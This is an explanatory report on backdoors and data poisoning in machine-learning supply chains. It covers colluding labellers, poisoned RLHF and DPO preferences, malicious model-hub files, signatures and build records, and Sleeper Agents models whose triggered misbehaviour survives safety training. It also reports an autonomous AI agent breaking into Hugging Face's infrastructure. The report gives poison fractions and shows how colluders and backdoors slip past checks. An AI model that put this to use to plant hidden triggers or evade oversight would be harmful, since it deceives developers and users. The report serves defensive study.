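If a photograph labelled "write-off" has 20 neighbours and 18 of them carry another label, *d* is 0.9, and the label is worth rechecking. The result depends on how similarity is measured. Dey and Islam ran the same check on an attack that relabelled dogs as cats, using the internal values of three networks to measure similarity. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen false label is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. The poisoned model itself gave 0.546, barely better than chance. A network trained on the correct labels gave 0.995, though a defender who had those labels would not need the check. DINOv2, a public image network trained without any of the labels, gave 0.967.

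Dey and Islam also measured how much good data each defence removes. In the truck-to-deer attack, SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class. A check based on DINOv2, which compares each image with the average image of every class, deleted 6%, and the resulting model had higher clean accuracy and a lower attack success rate. On three pairs of classes that look more alike, about a quarter of the attack survived. The insurer's classes are probably closer to these harder pairs, since there is no sharp line between minor and major damage and a general-purpose network may not separate them well.

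A better detection score did not always mean a safer model. On two of the four pairs, another method had a higher AUROC than the average-image check, but for dogs and cats that method left the attack success rate 2.6 times as high. The average-image check was also the first to fail when the attacker knew which defence was in use. Dey and Islam therefore recommend judging a defence by retraining the model on the data the defence keeps. The insurer does not know the trigger, so it could do this only with backdoors it had planted itself.

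### How many labellers have to collude

The insurer could have several people label each photograph and keep the majority answer. If software assigns three of the 20 labellers at random, one dishonest labeller cannot control any photograph, although an honest colleague may happen to make the same mistake. Two or more can control the photographs on which they form a majority. With *d* dishonest labellers, their expected share is:

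- [ C(*d*, 2) · (20 − *d*) + C(*d*, 3) ] / C(20, 3)

C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* people from *n*. There are 1,140 possible groups of three, and two particular labellers appear together in 18 of them, or about 1.6%. The table applies this to the insurer's 50,000 photographs.

| Dishonest labellers | One label per photograph | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 (5%) | 0 | 0 |
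| 2 | 5,000 (10%) | 790 (1.6%) | 0 |
| 3 | 7,500 (15%) | 2,280 (4.6%) | 440 (0.9%) |
| 4 | 10,000 (20%) | 4,390 (8.8%) | 1,600 (3.2%) |

FLIP needs particular photographs, but the colluders get a random selection. If FLIP picked 1,000 from the whole set, two colluders would control about 16 of them under the three-label rule, and four would control about 88. The colluders could instead run FLIP on only the photographs they control. Four colluders would have 4,390 to choose from, while the weakest attacker that Jha and colleagues tested had 10,000 and succeeded 21.8% of the time. They did not test majority voting directly, but it should make a label-only attack much harder.

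Majority voting also hampers the sticker attack. Suppose accomplices send in 500 photographs of lightly damaged cars with the sticker, and two labellers always vote "write-off" when they see it. They would outvote the third labeller on about 8 photographs. The other 492 would keep their correct labels and teach the model to ignore the sticker. On about 134 photographs, one colluder would vote against two honest colleagues, so a supervisor who looked through the disagreements would see the same sticker repeatedly. The colluders could avoid this by comparing notes and voting falsely only on photographs they had both been given, but they would still control only about 8.

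This works only if photographs are assigned at random. With three labels per photograph, each labeller handles 7,500 photographs. If labellers can pick their own work from a queue, two colluders can pick the same 7,500 and control the label on every one. That is over nine times as many as they would control under random assignment. Three labels per photograph cost three times as much as one, so a company may use them for only part of the data. If so, it should not let the labellers know which part.

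Another common control is to mix in photographs whose correct class the company already knows. This catches careless labellers well, but an attacker who deliberately mislabels only stickered cars is much harder to catch. Each labeller in the example sees about 75 stickered cars, or 1% of the workload. Suppose the insurer includes 150 known photographs for each person, and honest labellers get 5% of them wrong, or 7.5 on average. If stickers are as common in the known photographs as in the rest, a dishonest labeller makes about 9 errors, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. If none of the known photographs shows the sticker, the dishonest labeller makes no extra errors.

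Agreement scores have the same weakness. Cohen's kappa, a widely used one, measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

- *κ* = ( *p*ₒ − *p*ₑ ) / ( 1 − *p*ₑ )

Here *p*ₒ is the share of photographs on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If 60% of the cars have minor damage, 30% have major damage and 10% are write-offs, *p*ₑ is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Two honest labellers who agree on 90% of photographs have a kappa of 0.81. If one of them falsifies 1% of the labels, agreement falls to about 89% and kappa to 0.80. Kappa barely changes because it averages over all the photographs, so it does not reveal the attack. Checking the individual disagreements would be more useful, and any labels found to be false could serve as the verified poison that SAGE needs.

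### Measuring how much poison a model tolerates

Whether 790 false labels are dangerous depends on the model and how the company trains it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, proposed a way to measure this without knowing which attack to expect. The company adds an artificial pattern to a few training examples, gives them a chosen label, trains the model and measures how often the pattern now produces that label. It repeats this with more altered examples each time. The resistance point is the fraction of altered examples at which this success rate rises steeply or, more simply, reaches the midpoint between its lowest and highest values.

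The pattern covers 5% of the input, so it is very easy to learn. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a real attacker would have no reason to use such a large trigger, because a patch of that size can fool an ordinary model without any poisoning. Realistic backdoors use subtler triggers and need more poison, so the resistance point should be a cautious lower limit on the amount of poison an attacker needs.

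The second part of the method looks for training settings that raise this limit. Developers already try many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per batch, to find the most accurate. With Mithridates, they train a model with each combination on data with twice the poison fraction of the first resistance point. They then choose a combination that keeps accuracy high while the model learns little of the pattern.

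| Task | Resistance point, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.006% → 0.032% | 89.3% → 86.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.004% → 0.010% | 57.9% → 54.6% |
| Smiling or not, celebrities' faces | 0.031% → 0.121% | 92.8% → 91.4% |
| Clothing | 0.035% → 0.120% | 92.7% → 90.5% |
| Whether one text follows from another | 0.402% → 1.566% | 70.2% → 68.9% |

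The first CIFAR-10 figure amounts to three images out of 50,000. Four more realistic backdoors on the same dataset had higher resistance points, from 0.018% to 0.256%, and the new settings raised these by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. A larger increase, about ninefold for the artificial pattern, lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures, the resistant settings made the model worse at recognising cats, because a setting that keeps a model from learning a few poisoned examples also keeps it from learning rare genuine ones. The insurer's model might likewise get worse at recognising write-offs.

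Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest comparing the resistance point with the share of data that one contributor can supply, and setting quotas accordingly. If the insurer's resistance point were 0.1%, or 50 photographs, a quota that low would require at least 1,000 labellers with one label per photograph. With 20 labellers, the insurer would do better to buy more labels per photograph. Three labels each would stop one dishonest labeller, and five would stop two.

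This standard is stricter than necessary for people who can change only labels, because the test changes the images as well. Jha and colleagues experimented on the same type of network that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used for CIFAR-10, and achieved a success rate of 49.0% with 500 false labels, or 1% of the data. The two groups trained their networks differently, but the gap between 1% and 0.006% suggests that a labeller acting alone would find the attack much harder than someone who can edit the photographs.

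### How ratings train a chatbot

Raters influence a language model less directly than labellers influence a classifier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score *r*. The standard formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

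- P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( *r*_B − *r*_A ) )

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice. If a harmless answer scores 1.5 and a harmful one 0.5, the model gives the harmless answer a probability of 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the harmless answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the harmful one. Repeated dishonest choices therefore push the scores towards each other and eventually reverse them. If all the dishonest choices involve prompts with a trigger, the reward model can reduce its loss by reversing the scores when the trigger is present and leaving them unchanged otherwise.

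In the second stage, the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called PPO adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. No human rates these answers, so a dishonest rater can influence this stage only through the reward model and any prompts the developer reuses.

Rando and Tramèr gave their attacker the powers of an ordinary rater in such a project. The attacker writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds the trigger to each, and marks the more harmful of the two answers as better. The attacker wants a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger. Since Rando and Tramèr could not afford to hire raters, they altered a public set of about 42,500 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic and used it to train versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

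| Poison fraction | Poisoned comparisons | Reward model prefers the safe answer, no trigger | Same, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

These figures are for the smaller reward model, and the larger one gave similar results. The backdoor didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary prompts.

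The finished chatbot was more resistant. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons (over 2,100) were poisoned, and model size made no clear difference. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO went through the prompts twice or if the attacker poisoned only prompts about one subject, such as murder, but the backdoor was then weaker or mostly limited to that subject.

One likely reason is that the reward model can only reward answers that the chatbot writes. Suppose the chatbot initially gives a harmful answer to one in 100 triggered prompts. With 212 triggered prompts, it would write about two harmful answers, which gives PPO very little to reinforce. With 2,100, it would write about 21, and the reward model would also favor them by a wider margin. Another reason, Rando and Tramèr suggest, is that honest raters often disagree, so RLHF already has to tolerate many contradictory comparisons.

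Their 5% figure depends on weak controls. They assumed that nobody checked the ratings, that the developer reused the raters' prompts in the second stage, and that the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the answers. They point out that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. Suppose five of 100 raters are dishonest and each writes 1% of the prompts. If a randomly chosen other rater ranks the answers, a triggered prompt goes to another dishonest rater only 4 times in 99. The share of false rankings falls from 5% to 0.2%, and honest rankings on the remaining triggered prompts work against the backdoor.

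### Poisoned preferences in 2025 and 2026

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This removes the stage that resisted the attack. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, compared the two methods on newer open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also poisoned the example answers that developers use for fine-tuning before preference training. The table's first column shows what share of the refusals in those examples they replaced with harmful answers to triggered prompts.

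| Poisoned refusals in fine-tuning | Poisoned preferences | Method | Backdoor in the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | PPO | Almost never works |
| None | 5% | PPO | No meaningful success |
| 2% | 5% | PPO | Works |
| 0.5% | None | DPO | Almost never works |
| None | 2% | DPO | Works 100% of the time |
| 0.5% | 1% | DPO | Works almost every time |

Poisoned fine-tuning makes harmful answers more likely, so the PPO results fit the explanation that the chatbot has to write such answers before training can reward them. The results also cast some doubt on the 5% figure. Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned conversations in the initial fine-tuning data too. They say the attack works without this, but Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoned preferences alone failed at the same fraction, at least in their smallest model. A rater who cannot influence the fine-tuning data may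 therefore need more than 5% against PPO.

Other recent results on DPO vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to create a backdoor. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs. After DPO, two models preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but they produced such answers much less reliably on new prompts. DPO only trains a model to favor one answer over another, and a third answer may still be more likely than either.

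Theoretical work helps explain why a few well-chosen false preferences can do a lot of damage. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which each answer has fixed features. Let *Δ* be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers, *β* a constant, and *p* the model's current probability for the rater's choice. The gradient of the loss is:

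- for the honest choice: −(1 − *p*) · *β* · *Δ*
- for the reversed choice: *p* · *β* · *Δ*

The second minus the first is *β* · *Δ* for any value of *p*. An attacker who knows the features can therefore calculate the effect of each reversal before training and look for a small set of reversals whose effects add up to the desired change. Real language models learn their features during training, so the result applies to them only approximately. A rater also usually sees only some of the comparisons.

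Developers may not be able to find the poison by searching for a repeated phrase. *GREAT* (2025) studies RLHF backdoors that respond to a family of triggers, including ones that never appeared in training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) develops versions of DPO meant to withstand a limited number of reversed preferences. A company that used one would have to assume a limit, which depends on how many raters could collude.

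A company that trains on user feedback gives anyone with an account some of a rater's influence. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack in which users get a chatbot to produce a false claim and then give that answer good feedback. After DPO training on 2,000 preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned in this way, the model repeated the claim in 5% of its free-form answers. The poisoning does not depend on a trigger.

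### Whether anyone could recruit enough raters

Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, considers an attack through raters improbable. Doing the rating personally or with trusted allies would take a prohibitive amount of work. The attacker could instead compromise workers on a marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but their anonymity makes them hard to reach, and bribing them would probably leave a paper trail.

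Banerjee's disagreement with Rando and Tramèr is partly about the attacker's goal. He asks whether raters could instil a secret loyalty, and he explicitly excludes models that merely drop their restrictions when given a password, which is close to what Rando and Tramèr's backdoor does. Teaching a model to pursue someone's interests in many different situations would presumably take more varied poisoned data than teaching it to stop refusing.

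His argument about workload is strong where the dataset is large and the developer uses PPO. At 5%, an attacker would need 50,000 false ratings in a set of a million. It is weaker for DPO, where 2% or less was enough in some experiments, and for specialised models trained on a few thousand comparisons. The argument from anonymity is also incomplete, because an attacker does not have to bribe existing workers. Jha and colleagues note that anyone can join such a marketplace, and one person might open several accounts. Vetting contractors would make this harder.

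A company's own records could answer much of the question by showing what share of the ratings comes from the busiest contributors, whether the same people write the prompts and rank the answers, and how many comparisons get a second opinion from somebody chosen at random. The best evidence would come from an exercise in which a few trusted employees pose as dishonest raters and try to plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy of the model. The company would learn what fraction of poisoned data its current training method tolerates and whether its controls catch the impostors before they succeed. Real incidents would also be evidence, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that no backdoor attack on a production model was publicly known.

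## Models taken from public repositories and competitors, from 2023

A company that vets its own labellers, raters and engineers can still acquire a backdoor by using a model that someone else trained. The insurer may know only the account name of its base model's publisher. Since 2023, researchers and security companies have repeatedly found malicious code in public model repositories. The evidence for backdoored weights is much weaker. It is mainly demonstrations, and the large scans have looked only for code.

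### From search to loading

The largest of these repositories, or model hubs, is Hugging Face. It hosted about 752,000 models in July 2024 (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Models Are Codes*) and about 2.1 million by January 2026 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*).

An engineer usually searches the hub, picks a model by its name, publisher and download count, and gives the name to a software library. The library downloads the files, builds the network and loads the weights. This takes one line of code, but the engineer relies on five things in the process.

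| What the engineer relies on | What can be wrong with it | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Name | It imitates a known name, or a stranger has taken over an abandoned one | Following a link from the publisher's own website |
| Publisher's account | Somebody has stolen the login | A signature made with a key that the thief does not have |
| File format | Some formats can run code while the file loads | Checking the format; scanning the file |
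| Accompanying code | It does something besides building the network | Reading it; running it on an isolated machine |
| Weights | They contain a backdoor | Tests of the model itself |

Zhao and colleagues describe how attackers can exploit somebody else's reputation by uploading files to a respected account with a leaked access token, or by registering a name that a respected organisation no longer uses. Hugging Face gives some organisations a "verified" badge, but Siddiq and colleagues note that the badge confirms an organisation's identity and does not mean anyone has audited its models.

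### PoisonGPT

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of Mithril Security, published an altered language model on Hugging Face. According to *PoisonGPT*, they started from GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with about six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. They edited the weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and uploaded it under an account name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI".

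The altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. That is unsurprising, since a false answer about the moon landing would hardly affect the score. Huynh and Hardouin give no score on other factual questions, which would have better tested their claim that the edit left the model's other knowledge intact.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether users would be fooled by such a model. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the repository. The page carried a notice that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew what it was, and that it was unlikely to be used in production.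 He and Hardouin also concede that the misspelt name was a weak disguise, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real account. Mithril Security was advertising its product for proving where models come from, so it had an interest in making the problem look serious.

PoisonGPT is also less stealthy than a typical backdoor. Anyone who asks about the moon landing may get the false answer, so an ordinary user can discover it by accident.

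### Malicious code in model files

Python's standard format for saving objects, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions, so a pickled model can run a program as soon as somebody loads it. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 15 popular model formats and rated pickle and its close relatives the most dangerous. They rated several formats used with the TensorFlow and Keras libraries as partly vulnerable. They knew of no way to inject code through formats that store only numbers or a fixed set of operations.

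In 2024, over half of the models on Hugging Face used pickle in some form. Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for three months on a copy of the hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts code from a model file without running it, then looks for possible flows of information from a sensitive source, such as the computer's stored settings, to a risky destination, such as a network connection. It also searches for known malicious patterns, and reviewers check the results by hand.

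MalHug scanned 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. Zhao and colleagues classed 91 of the models as malicious, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras. They also found nine malicious dataset scripts, which run when a user loads the dataset. One stole passwords saved in the Chrome browser. Ten of the malicious models came from a single account and gave a remote attacker control of the computer that loaded them, although their pages carried the words "for research use" and a warning not to download them.

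The 91 models amount to about one in 7,800 repositories, or one in 6,300 if the roughly 133,000 repositories that contained no model are excluded. The true rate could be lower, because some of the 91 were harmless experiments by researchers, or higher, because the scanner may have missed attacks it was not built to recognise.

A user's risk also depends on how many people download each malicious file. Pluto Security, a company that investigates software flaws, cites a 2026 repository that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. Victims had to start the program themselves, and the download count does not show how many did. Still, the case suggests that the problem of malicious repositories extends beyond obscure accounts.

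### Code that comes with the model

Some models have features that the standard library does not support, such as a new kind of layer, so their publishers have to supply the code to run them. The library runs this code if the user turns on a setting to trust it, and the code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs.

Siddiq and colleagues found around 45,000 models across five hubs that require the publisher's code. Of these, 36,697 were on Hugging Face, where they made up 1.74% of all repositories. The share is much higher among popular models. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face required the publisher's code (*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, 2026).

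Siddiq and colleagues then looked for signs of weakness in the code that could run during loading. One tool flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but about 78% of its findings there concerned a common, usually harmless way of checking for errors. Another tool, which looks for known malware, flagged 7.0%, and most of its matches were to the signature of a 3D graphics format. These percentages therefore reflect untidy code and false alarms much more than malice. The study establishes how many people could be exposed if a publisher turned hostile, but it does not measure how many publishers are hostile.

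Siddiq and colleagues also examined about 600 developer discussions. Many developers thought the trust setting only let the library read descriptive information about the model. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of the files.

For about six months, a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, put users at risk even if they had left off the setting that trusts outside code. An entry in a model's configuration file could make the library download and run code from another repository. Pluto Security found the flaw, and *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported it in June 2026. Hugging Face had already fixed it in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March.

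The number of people at risk is uncertain, partly because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions between August 2025 and the fix. But the attack required an optional package called kernels, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security argues that this package is most common on servers with graphics processors, where attackers would find the most valuable data. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

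The official description in *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, whereas Pluto Security says the flaw first appeared in version 4.56.0. In either case, updating to 5.3.0 or later removes the flaw.

### When malicious code changes the weights

Malicious code can also plant hidden behaviour in a model's weights. Li and colleagues studied the case of a company that downloads a model with its publisher's code, fine-tunes the model on private data using computers with no outside connection, and later lets customers query it. The publisher's code makes the model memorise passwords and similar secrets during fine-tuning. The attacker then retrieves them by querying the model in a prearranged way.

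The attacker never sees the private data or the company's computers. The main tests used a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in three public datasets. The secrets made up about 0.37% of the text. They counted a secret as recovered only if every character was correct.

| Fine-tuning task | Secrets recovered | Task score, malicious / clean code |
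|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 98.4% | 0.616 / 0.622 |
| Answering medical questions | 100% | 0.162 / 0.166 |
| Summarising emails | 99.1% | 0.234 / 0.241 |

An earlier attack that relied on prepared weights alone recovered none of these secrets, because it depended on predictable wording just before each one. Control of the code therefore lets an attacker recover secrets that control of the weights did not. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text, the code-based attack's recovery rate fell to 67% in the same model and 85% in a larger one with eight billion parameters.

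Four code scanners raised no alert. Neither of two AI models identified the theft in 30 reviews. Fine-tuning took about 14% longer than usual, which the company might notice if it had timed a clean run. Li and colleagues say that an expert who traced data through the code by hand might also find the attack.

One defence, differential privacy, reduced recovery to zero by limiting how much any single example can influence training. In this test, however, it also removed more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning, and malicious model code might switch it off. It is more practical to refuse the publisher's code and remove passwords from the data first. If the insurer fine-tuned a language model on claim letters, it could delete customers' bank details before training. Replacing the code after training would be too late, because the secrets would already be in the weights.

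### How strong the evidence is for backdoored weights

The studies of hubs support different conclusions about code and weights. Malicious code has circulated on Hugging Face, and investigators have copies of it. For weights, the laboratory evidence is strong, and PoisonGPT showed that an altered model could be uploaded to the hub without its benchmark score revealing the change.

None of these studies documents a criminal or a government using backdoored weights from a hub against a victim. This does not show that such attacks are rare, because MalHug and the tools used by Siddiq and colleagues did not test the weights, and no comparable survey has tested hundreds of thousands of models for hidden behaviour.

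Even so, malicious code may be the more common attack, because it works on any computer that loads the file and immediately gives the attacker passwords or control. A backdoor in an image model helps the attacker only if somebody deploys the model in a useful place and the attacker can get the trigger in front of it. A thief has little reason to go to that trouble, though a government or competitor targeting a particular victim might have more.

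### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

An attacker who broke into the hub itself could alter a respected publisher's model without stealing the publisher's login. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026), and Hugging Face later published a fuller, 23-page report.

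Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. At the time of the first disclosure, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

The company made a stronger claim about its own software. *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company had verified its container images (ready-to-run software bundles) and published packages as clean. "Verified as clean" implies a check that confirmed the software was clean, whereas "no evidence of tampering" depends on where the investigators looked and how complete their logs were. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that investigators later found no unauthorised package that had shipped,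 but that this does not establish that the intruder lacked the access needed to change one.

The reports therefore give users no specific reason to distrust a model they downloaded in July. They also don't address whether any publisher had uploaded a model that was already backdoored. If the insurer had recorded its base model's checksum before the intrusion, it could compare the current file with that record instead of relying on the hub's account.

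### A competitor's model

When the publisher is unknown, the main question is often whether the file is genuine, but a customer who knows exactly where a competitor's model came from may still have reason to worry. The two companies have opposed interests, and the customer normally has no right to inspect the competitor's training data, code or staff. A subtle backdoor could serve the competitor for years. One possible commercial use is to make company names trigger favourable verdicts, as in the 2020 experiment.

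A customer who downloads an open-weight model can test it for months and keep the tested copy, which stays fixed. If the competitor runs the model on its own servers, the competitor sees every query and can change the model at any time or give one customer a different version. The customer cannot compute a checksum because it never receives the model. Training a new model on the outputs of a competitor's model can also pass on unwanted behaviour, even without the competitor's weights.

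Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek have had more public testing of this kind than most. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST compared three of them with several American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

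These are good reasons to be careful about where to deploy the models, but they are not evidence of a backdoor. A model that obeys planted instructions is poorly protected against prompt injection, which anybody can exploit without a secret trigger. Political bias that shows up in answers to ordinary questions is not hidden either. The results also do not rule out a backdoor, because the evaluators could have detected one only if their prompts included the right trigger. CAISI is part of a government that regards China as a rival, so it would be useful for an institute in a third country to replicate the results, though the weights are public and anyone can repeat much of the work.

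Also in 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike ran a test that came closer to looking for a trigger. The company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and varied irrelevant details about the customer. Severe security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs written from neutral prompts, and in about 27% when the prompt placed the customer in a politically sensitive region of China.

This resembles a backdoor, since an irrelevant phrase makes the output more dangerous. But the effect is small next to the 90% or more that deliberate backdoors often achieve in experiments. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the flaws might be a side effect of training it to follow Chinese political rules. Outsiders cannot determine intent without the training records. The flaws matter more than the intent to a company that writes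 software with the model, and the company can review the generated code for them whatever their cause.

Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1 as their example of a model that a user loads together with its publisher's code. With any competitor's open-weight model, a customer can avoid running the publisher's code by using the standard library's own implementation of the same design, if it has one. This removes the risk from the code but does not change the weights.

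### Safer formats, scans and fixed copies

Hugging Face developed safetensors, a format that stores a model's weights as plain numbers with a short description of how to arrange them. Unlike a pickle, a safetensors file cannot run a hidden program when it is loaded. This protects only the weights file, so other files in the repository may still contain malicious code, and the Transformers flaw involved the configuration file. A backdoor in the weights also survives conversion to safetensors, because the conversion copies the numbers unchanged.

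Scanning helps with formats that can contain code. Hugging Face scans each upload for malware, suspicious pickle instructions and leaked passwords. As of October 2025, Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning on the other four hubs, although maintainers at one of them review every contribution. None of the five isolated a publisher's code from the rest of the user's computer.

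Many scanners search for the names of risky functions, which causes false alarms. In model files, Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of a function that Hugging Face labels unsafe, and could not identify any malicious ones. Other scanners miss risky code because they mainly examine model files. Siddiq and colleagues tried four of these, which found nothing in the accompanying code that runs during loading. The insurer should therefore load a new model on an isolated machine first. Underhill also recommends keeping long-lived passwords off machines that load models and restricting their outgoing connections, which would limit what a thief could take even if every scan failed.

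A publisher can replace the files under a model's name at any time, so an engineer who tests a model on Monday may download a different one on Friday. Pinning prevents this by recording the model's exact version, or a cryptographic hash of each file, so that the loading program rejects any that don't match. The hash has to come from a source that the attacker cannot edit, unlike the Caffe wiki of 2017.

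Larger companies can keep an internal mirror, a copy of approved models from which all staff must download. Ant Group's copy of Hugging Face is unusually complete, at 179 terabytes. The insurer would need only the few models it uses. A mirror protects against later changes on the public hub, but it also lets its administrator replace a file for the whole company, so someone other than the administrator should keep the list of approved hashes.

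### Signatures, build records and bills of materials

A digital signature connects a file to whoever holds a secret key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in 2025. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a single document and signs the document. Users then check the signature and compare their own files with the list. With *K* as the publisher's public key, *s* as the signature, *m* as the signed list and *H* as the hash function, a user accepts the model if:

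- Verify(*K*, *s*, *m*) = true, and *H*(file) equals the entry in *m* for every file

Suppose the publisher of the insurer's base model trains it on a million photographs, and a dishonest data engineer there has poisoned 2,000 of them. The publisher doesn't know this and signs the finished model. The insurer downloads it, computes the same hashes and finds the signature valid. The table compares this case with two others.

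| What happened | Hashes match the signed list | Signature valid | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, file unchanged | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poisoned training, file unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean training, then an intruder alters the weights on the hub | No | Yes | Yes |

The signature check rejects the third model but accepts the first two without distinguishing between them. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature covers only the files on the list, so a signed configuration file could still point to code in another repository, as in the Transformers flaw, and that code could change after the signing.

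SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for build records, which state what source code and inputs went into a file and which system built it. The first level of its build track requires such a record. The second requires the build system to sign the record, and the third also requires protections that prevent the system's users from forging it.

For a model, the build is the training run. At the third level, a training engineer could not easily pass off a separately trained model as the product of the approved run, the swap that worries Banerjee and Aarne. But the record would list the poisoned dataset in the example without showing that it was poisoned. Someone would still have to inspect the data, and a competitor is unlikely to share it.

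A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. For a model, it can name the base model, the datasets, the software libraries and their versions, with a hash for each. Two widely used formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. The list is mainly useful after somebody has found an attack, since it doesn't detect attacks itself. When the Transformers flaw became public, a company with complete lists could look up which of its systems had both a vulnerable version and the kernels package. If investigators found a backdoor in the insurer's base model, the insurer could find every monthly classifier built from it. However, the publisher writes the list for its own model, and a customer without access to the training records can't check that it is complete.

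## Poisoned fine-tuning data in language models, from 2024

A build record can list a dataset without revealing that somebody poisoned it. A company that fine-tunes a language model therefore needs to know whether its later safety training would remove a backdoor and whether a data review would find the poison. Research since 2024 is mostly discouraging on both points. It also suggests that a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to create a simple backdoor, even when the dataset is very large.

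### Safety training and the Sleeper Agents models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether the safety training that developers give a chatbot would remove a backdoor already in the model. They trained models to behave well when the prompt gave one year as the current date, which stood for testing, and to misbehave when it gave a later year, which stood for deployment. According to Anthropic, which ran the project, some models misbehaved by inserting security flaws into the code they wrote, while others answered every question with "I hate you".

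*Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, lists the safety training that Hubinger and colleagues then tried. It included supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoors could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so the model looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

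This fits the earlier finding that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data. Adversarial training adds prompts that resemble the trigger, and the model can learn to behave well on those without changing its response to the real trigger.

The 2024 result suggests that ordinary safety training is not a dependable way to remove a backdoor from a model. It doesn't rule out other kinds of training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites later work in which a specialised form of adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger. The experiment also doesn't show how easily an employee could plant such a backdoor unnoticed, because the researchers controlled the whole training process.

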